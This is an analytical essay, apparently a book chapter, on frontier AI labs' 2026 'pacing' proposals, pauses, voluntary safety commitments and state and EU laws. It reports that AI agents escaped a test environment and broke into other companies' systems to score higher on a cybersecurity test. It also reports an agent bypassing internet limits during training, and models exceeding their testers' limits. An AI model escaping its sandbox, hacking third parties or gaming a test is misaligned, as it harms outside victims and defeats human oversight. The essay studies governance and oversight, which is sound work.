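The new word, "pacing", came from the labs' own staff. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported that they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that senior executives had also signed, and that the tools were for slowing development if it ever became necessary. The signatories had not yet asked anyone to slow down. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

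A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names two of the companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare for AI's new abilities.

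OpenAI endorsed the letter cautiously. The company said it believed that "at some point in the future" AI might be accelerating so fast that the world would need to pace it, according to the text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI had said nearly the same thing in February 2023, before the pause letter. Mowshowitz still welcomed the effort, arguing that companies and governments that had not prepared in advance would either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.

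### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei stopped making his call for a slowdown conditional, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

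His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier lab gives outside experts, such as METR's, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step by itself.
2. **Democratic coordination:** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
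3. **Global coordination:** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

The order follows from the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. Suppose two labs both prefer a slow race to a fast one, but each does better by speeding ahead whatever the other does. Both then speed ahead and end up with the result they like less. A promise to slow down doesn't change this if nobody can tell whether a lab is keeping it. Embedded evaluators would let each lab see what the other was doing, so each could slow down on condition that its rival did.

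The last two steps resemble the coalition of labs that Amodei's adviser Page Hedley proposed at OpenAI in 2017. As Alexander recounts, Hedley imagined that the coalition would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO.

Anthropic also faced pressure from within. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned that week, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Joe Benton had left the company's safety team two weeks earlier to work on independent evaluations. This resembles the Trojan horse story about the Equator Principles. Amodei later said that many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice. A company that recruits people this way will hurt itself if it disappoints them.

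Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators as well. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that he had already discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival labs, at a staff meeting. Hassabis supported the proposal, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would address neither of Amodei's worries, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and a lab can use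 a model to build its successor without selling it.

Amodei's last two steps depend on governments, and the first responses were discouraging. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". China had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted tighter limits on advanced chip sales to China so that it would not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Later that month the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

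### How pacing differs from a pause

Amodei was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Amodei's pacing, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to act** | Every lab | Every developer | Anthropic first, then labs in democracies, then other countries |
| **What stops** | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Nothing in particular; capabilities improve more slowly |
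| **For how long** | At least six months | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | As long as companies need to align and safeguard their models |
| **Trigger** | None; it should start at once | None; it should start at once | Self-improving AI and the Hugging Face attack, so it should start now |
| **Who verifies** | Not named, though the pause must be verifiable | Not named | Embedded outside evaluators |

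The second and third rows of the table show where the meaning of "slowing down" became much weaker. A lab that trained a stronger model every four months could switch to one every five and say it was "pacing". Amodei was more specific about verification, however, than the campaigners, who had never said who would monitor the labs or what access those monitors would need.

He also explained why he had rejected a pause before. He wrote that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" and that in 2023 there was no good answer. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now use models to study in detail how training can go wrong, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

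This argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but the letter's signatories had an answer to his question. They wanted to use the six months to write common safety standards and arrange outside audits, which are close to Amodei's first two steps. Neither task required a model that could deceive people. If labs had begun this work in 2023, they might not have been arranging access for evaluators while their agents were already breaking into other companies.

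Pacing also fits Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, since someone who accepted it would naturally propose a slowdown that bound everybody.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Between July and November both OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work.

| | What stopped | What came before | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, summer** | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
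| **Anthropic, summer** | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own; riskier training environments, for several weeks | Milder incidents in its own tests | It released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent got round limits on its internet access during training | It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
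| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Smaller-scale research continued |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the lengths of the summer stops. The stops affected reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

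The Press Trust of India described the incident of 20 September in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters said in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set.

These stops were mostly for repairs, much as an airline might ground its planes to replace a cracked part without deciding to fly less overall. OpenAI's stops and Anthropic's summer ones followed an incident, covered the work that had gone wrong, and were meant to end once the company had better safeguards. They show that a lab will interrupt expensive work when its own systems behave alarmingly, but they give little evidence of whether it would slow down while everything seemed to be working.

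The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI later said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Shelving a nearly finished model is the kind of sacrifice that distinguishes a company that believes in slowing down from one that only talks about it. The size of the sacrifice is harder to judge, because a company has ordinary commercial reasons not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and a pause in training can free chips for paying customers. Siddiqui reports that in September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was so heavily used.

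In September Eric Hal Schwartz made the sceptics' main point in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. No company that supported pacing had named a model it would delay as a result, or said whether slowing down meant an extra week of tests or six months between models. Both companies had released new models that month, though before Amodei's essay. Schwartz added that labs control their own release schedules, so they could slow down without waiting for a law. Vance found it "a little bit weird" that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

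Part of this criticism became outdated on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him saying that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". He said Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by January. The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one.

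This is the closest example in the record to a general slowdown, because it has a date, applies to a named stage of work, and was not forced by an accident. Anthropic took this step alone, with no rival promising to match it, nine months after arguing that it could not commit to stopping alone. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following them. They had dealt with over 18,000 weaknesses in Anthropic's internal systems.

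The delay was evidently useful, but a company with 18,000 security problems also had good business reasons to fix them, especially since it had gone public eleven days before the announcement. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. Many things can move a share price in one morning, but investors clearly did not treat the delay as a disaster.

### Fourteen days

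In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offered what he called a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days and described Anthropic's shorter wait as a first small step.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the race to superintelligence to stop, was appalled. In September he had imagined someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and complained that Amodei proposed slowing to 50 when he needed to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

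His post includes an assumption that helps to show the size of the offer. Suppose that once self-improvement takes off, it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of ability. The most that the waiting periods could add is:

- 6 × 14 days = 84 days, or 12 weeks
- 6 × 60 days = 360 days, or about a year
- 6 × 90 days = 540 days, or about a year and a half

The real delay would be shorter, because Anthropic's staff and its older models would continue the research during each wait. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these assumptions, the rule he recommends could add nearly that much time, but the one Anthropic adopted could not.

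In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is close to the doubling at which the RSP's remaining commitments to delay can apply, although the two measurements may not be the same.

### Evaluators and yardsticks

Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October, and Amodei said in November that embedded evaluators had begun work. The White House accord that the leading companies signed in September recommended similar steps. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the original commitment excellent but wrote that it had not been carried out in full. Labs were letting evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee, partly because they had trade secrets to protect.

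Amodei's model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. But those supervisors represent an authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds, and a company that dislikes the findings can end the arrangement. There is also some risk of channelling, since people who might have campaigned for a pause from outside now spend their time negotiating for access. Still, a lab gives up some control when it lets outsiders work inside it, which it does not do when it writes another framework.

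Amodei's answer is to make the arrangement compulsory. His outline for a federal law has five parts:

- published risk assessments, which companies would carry out before each training run and before using a model internally
- tests and audits by the government or licensed bodies, with power for a regulator to block a dangerous release
- embedded evaluators
- limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement
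- pacing of the frontier

This proposal would be much stricter than the state laws that now define a frontier model, and it revives an idea from the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, that a regulator might keep some models off the market. "Responsible scaling" came to require less of Anthropic as the company revised it, while "pacing" has so far come to cover stronger measures. In July it meant tools for a possible slowdown, and by November it included a proposed law and a delayed model. Mowshowitz supports the outline but doubts that it would constrain companies much, since a company could write a risk report that satisfied the rules and revealed very little.

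Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, arguing that people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits would change as confidence in safety methods grew. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model.

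OpenAI thinks the best basis for these thresholds is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, then:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. One that gives it 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Perplexity is useful because it changes smoothly as models improve, whereas models can go from failing most of a benchmark to passing nearly all of it within a year. But it depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so the labs would need to agree on both. It also measures general ability rather than danger, much like the threshold of 10^26 operations in Californian law.

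Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". If the company were the judge, a limit that rises with its confidence in its own methods would indeed be no limit. OpenAI says the standards should be shared so that cautious labs are not at a disadvantage, and that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. That is a large promise, but like the Charter's promise to stop competing, it applies to a situation that has not arisen.

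By the end of November, the two leading labs had each proposed a way to slow the industry. Anthropic's proposal was based on waiting periods and OpenAI's on test scores, and neither company had adopted the other's.

### Campaigners who still want a stop

The movement is still speaking out, so Trumpy's last condition for co-optation is not met. Häggström published his complaint two days after Amodei's second essay. Mowshowitz is friendlier, but thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is still "woefully inadequate", and that its racing to set an example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

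He repeats Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. The answer would settle much of how pacing differs from a pause. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. If China stopped too, the first reason would largely disappear, but the other two are reasons to keep building whatever anyone else does.

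## What the commitments changed in conduct and law

Some campaigners wanted AI companies to halt, but no company did so permanently. Others in the AI safety movement asked only that labs test models before release, let outsiders check the results, publish their safety rules, and hold back any model that proved too dangerous. Between 2023 and 2026 the companies promised governments most of these things, and legislators made some of them compulsory. In Gamson's terms, the promises count as new advantages only if the companies changed what they did.

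### The White House commitments, 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden met leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, who had agreed to eight promises. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces them. The companies would:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information about managing risks with each other, governments and researchers
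- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses
- develop ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks
- report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fail and how people should use them
- give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

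Only the first few of these eight commitments came from the movement's concerns, and the last asks an AI company to do work it would promote anyway. None would require a company to withhold a model.

Eight more companies made the same promises in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Officials presented the promises as temporary, calling them "an important bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' promises.

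No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. An outsider who suspected a breach would have had to look for evidence in the company's own publications, and only one of the eight commitments required the company to publish anything.

At the Bletchley summit that November, four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. This pledge was easier to check because Britain's AI Safety Institute knew whether it had been given access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a *Politico* report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute this access.

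### The Seoul commitments, 2024

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen original signatories included most of the big American labs, along with Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

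Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company also made a much larger promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

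This was very close to the pause that METR had made part of a responsible scaling policy eight months earlier. Companies with no roots in the AI safety movement, such as Samsung and Microsoft, were now promising it to two governments.

The companies kept considerable discretion, however. They would set their own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as their home governments. If they published their reasons, they could also change their approach "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which includes the promise to stop in paragraph IV. Anthropic explained its reasons at length when it narrowed its own pledge in February 2026, so it probably complied with the letter of the Seoul text while giving up the text's most demanding part.

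Outsiders can easily tell whether a company has published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve companies that had, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. It also lists 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having promised a framework but not produced one. Before the Seoul summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had such policies. Some of the nine companies that followed might have written one anyway, but these frameworks are still the clearest case of a commitment changing what companies did.

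Outsiders have a much harder time finding out whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the company runs the tests. In spring 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had crossed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and that it had sped up its work on safeguards. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) welcomed the disclosure but called it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. The paper points out that food and drug companies are not allowed to be the only judges of whether their products are safe. Without the framework, though, Google would have had no threshold to report on, and the public might never have heard about the result.

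### The White House accord, 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made both earlier sets of promises, did not sign.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes what each company agreed to set up:

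1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The wording about hacking reflects that year's events. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all admitted that their models had reached beyond their test environments.

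The accord contains no thresholds and no promise to stop, but its signatories accepted an outside auditor. At Seoul they had promised only to explain how outsiders were involved "if at all". The accord's value will depend on who the auditors are and what they examine. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government will not appoint a common auditor and the accord doesn't specify a testing method. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers includes a public report, so outsiders may never learn about a failure.

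Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In December his officials met the companies again to set some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then. The 2023 commitments had no deadlines, which made it harder to notice a broken promise.

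The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. He explained that "the word super is the best word of all", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than people, and campaigners had asked governments to ban its development a year before. Officials would now presumably apply the term to a chatbot for finding federal services, which another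 order set up that day. No AI company had changed the meaning of one of the movement's words as much. The change may not last, since in a poll cited by Crowell & Moring 53% of people preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred the new term.

### Scoring the promises of 2023

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford assessed all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned each of 30 phrases from the White House text into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussion.

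OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

A "no" means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a secretive company that kept its promises could still score badly. They were more lenient in other ways. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

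The companies did best on promises that required little of them. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which they also do to market them. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they don't make models that produce either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

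Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and none got full marks. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher figure can't be right. With three questions and no full marks, the other five companies could have scored at most 66.7% each, so the overall average could be at most 20.8%. Some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but several publish some details, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

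The scores don't show that the promises changed anybody's behaviour, because there are no scores from before July 2023. Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to comply, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, OpenAI's 83% partly reflects how closely the White House's list matched what the company was already doing.

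### Grading the frameworks

The twelve safety frameworks did much worse when Stelling and colleagues compared them with practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, included Simeon Campos, who had called responsible scaling policies "risk management done wrong" in 2023. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these groups, or 34% overall.

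That was the highest score. OpenAI got 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly because the standard is abstract, and industries like aviation have had decades to develop these practices. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing answer to each criterion from its rivals.

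Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least half marks for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. They are much vaguer about how much risk the company would tolerate, and no company scored as much as 25% on this. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will". This is sensible in a test of commitments, but it measures only what a company wrote, not what it did. They cite xAI, which promised to share the results of its safety tests and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds in cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

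SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third in the review with 24%. The review covers Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company dropped its general promise to stop. Stelling and colleagues marked other companies down for replacing firm promises with discretionary ones, so Anthropic's newer policy would probably lose points on that criterion, though it might regain some for its public Risk Reports.

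The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports the results of the institute's July 2026 index. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, mostly from public information. Five of the nine companies also completed the institute's survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

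| Company | White House promises, to December 2024 | Safety framework | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% | C |
| **Google** | 77% | 20% | C |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% | Fourth place |
| **xAI** | Did not sign | 16% | Fail |
| **Mistral** | Did not sign | None published | Fail |

The index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause at dangerous thresholds, and accused them of "moving the goalposts". The industry was weakest on existential safety, which includes whether companies could keep control of a much more capable system.

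The graders are not neutral, since the institute campaigns against the development of superintelligence and its panel included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who share many of its fears. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers add the safeguards. But the index's main finding doesn't depend on anyone's view of extinction risk, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's own published texts show that both now leave themselves more room to continue than they did in 2023.

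All three assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at or near the top, so the two companies that talk most about catastrophic risk also seem to do the most about it. The graders did not call any of the companies adequate.

### What the labs lobbied for

A company gives up almost nothing by signing a voluntary promise, so its lobbying over binding rules is better evidence of what it wants. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should consider a new agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

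California's SB 1047 divided the labs in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI opposed it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that Congress should set such rules and that the bill might drive talent out of California. Google and Meta also objected, while Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill.

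Anthropic first asked for large changes to the bill, including the removal of penalties for poor precautions when no harm had yet happened. After the legislature made many of these changes, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. This helped the bill more than OpenAI's letter did, but it was lukewarm support from a company founded on these fears for the strongest American bill then available. Newsom vetoed the bill.

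Anthropic was much more supportive of SB 53, which it endorsed in September 2025. By then the bill mainly required what Anthropic already did. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it and asked for a federal law. In Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

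The sharpest disagreement was over federal pre-emption, in which national law or policy overrides state law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei argued against the ban in *The New York Times*, calling it far too blunt, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. There are good reasons to prefer one national rule to fifty different ones, but Congress had not passed one, so the ban would have left the labs bound by little except their own promises.

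Political spending followed a similar pattern. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The committee soon campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

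Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI as a company wanted. Still, he was president of a lab that had expressed concern in its Charter about a race without time for safety precautions, and he was helping to fund a campaign against a legislator who had written some precautions into law. Anthropic's $20 million is the opposite kind of evidence, because it went to support rules that would bind Anthropic too, though they would also bind its rivals.

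Industry pressure also weakened a voluntary scheme. In June 2026 Trump ordered the government to set up a process for reviewing the most advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month of early access, down from 90 days in a draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who said Trump had delayed signing the draft after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser. This account doesn't say whether any frontier lab objected.

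The details of the review remained confidential. In September 2026 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until someone publishes them, the public can't tell what the companies agreed to or whether they are doing it.

### From company documents to legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework of the kind companies promised at Seoul. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must report on its risks and on how much outsiders helped to assess them. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report a catastrophic danger.

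A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Each fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, which would take in just over $500 million a year.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version legislators first passed.

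The EU can fine companies much more than California can. A company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice, which requires it to give its framework to the EU's AI Office and, in most cases, to have independent outsiders evaluate its riskiest models. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

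American legislators have been slower to require outside checks. SB 53 does not require companies to hire an auditor, although an earlier draft did. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois now requires safety audits, that California passed laws in October 2026 to validate AI auditors, and that Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that includes independent evaluation. The movement's vocabulary also appears in *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office that includes "catastrophic risks" among its definitions.

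If the law requires a company to follow its own safety framework but sets no minimum standard, the company takes the least legal risk by publishing a vague one. Suppose one lab writes "we will stop training if a model can help an amateur make a virus", and another writes "we may consider further measures, as appropriate". If both train a model with this ability and continue, the state can fine only the first lab, because only that lab made a clear promise.

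Companies have begun to separate the documents that bind them from the ones that describe their ideals. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Stelling and colleagues chose to grade the Responsible Scaling Policy because they found it more comprehensive. OpenAI likewise wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and kept its Preparedness Framework. Two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic could therefore rewrite its best-known promise without changing its compliance framework.

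### Held to their words, or asked for what they already did

One reading of these laws is that legislators trapped the companies with their own moral claims. The labs had said that AI could kill thousands of people and that responsible companies publish safety frameworks, so they could hardly call a law requiring frameworks unreasonable. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and even OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, asked mostly for consistency with other rules. A company that loses interest in safety can still delete a voluntary policy, but it must keep publishing a framework. Employees who see it break its rules have legal protection they didn't have in 2023.

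On the other reading, legislators wrote into law what the leading companies were already doing. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they acknowledged that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry practice, and justified the law on the grounds that what companies report is inconsistent. The provisions that would have cost the labs most, such as SB 1047's audits and New York's larger fines, disappeared before the laws took effect. Trump's accord called for internal safety teams, which Crowell & Moring point out many developers already had.

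The second reading better explains the content of the American laws. It is hard to find a duty in SB 53 that would have made Anthropic or OpenAI cancel a model they released. The first reading is more convincing for companies that had done less, because a law based on the leaders' habits can still force them to catch up. xAI, for example, had to publish a framework whether or not it still wanted to, and it can no longer skip a safety report without risking a fine.

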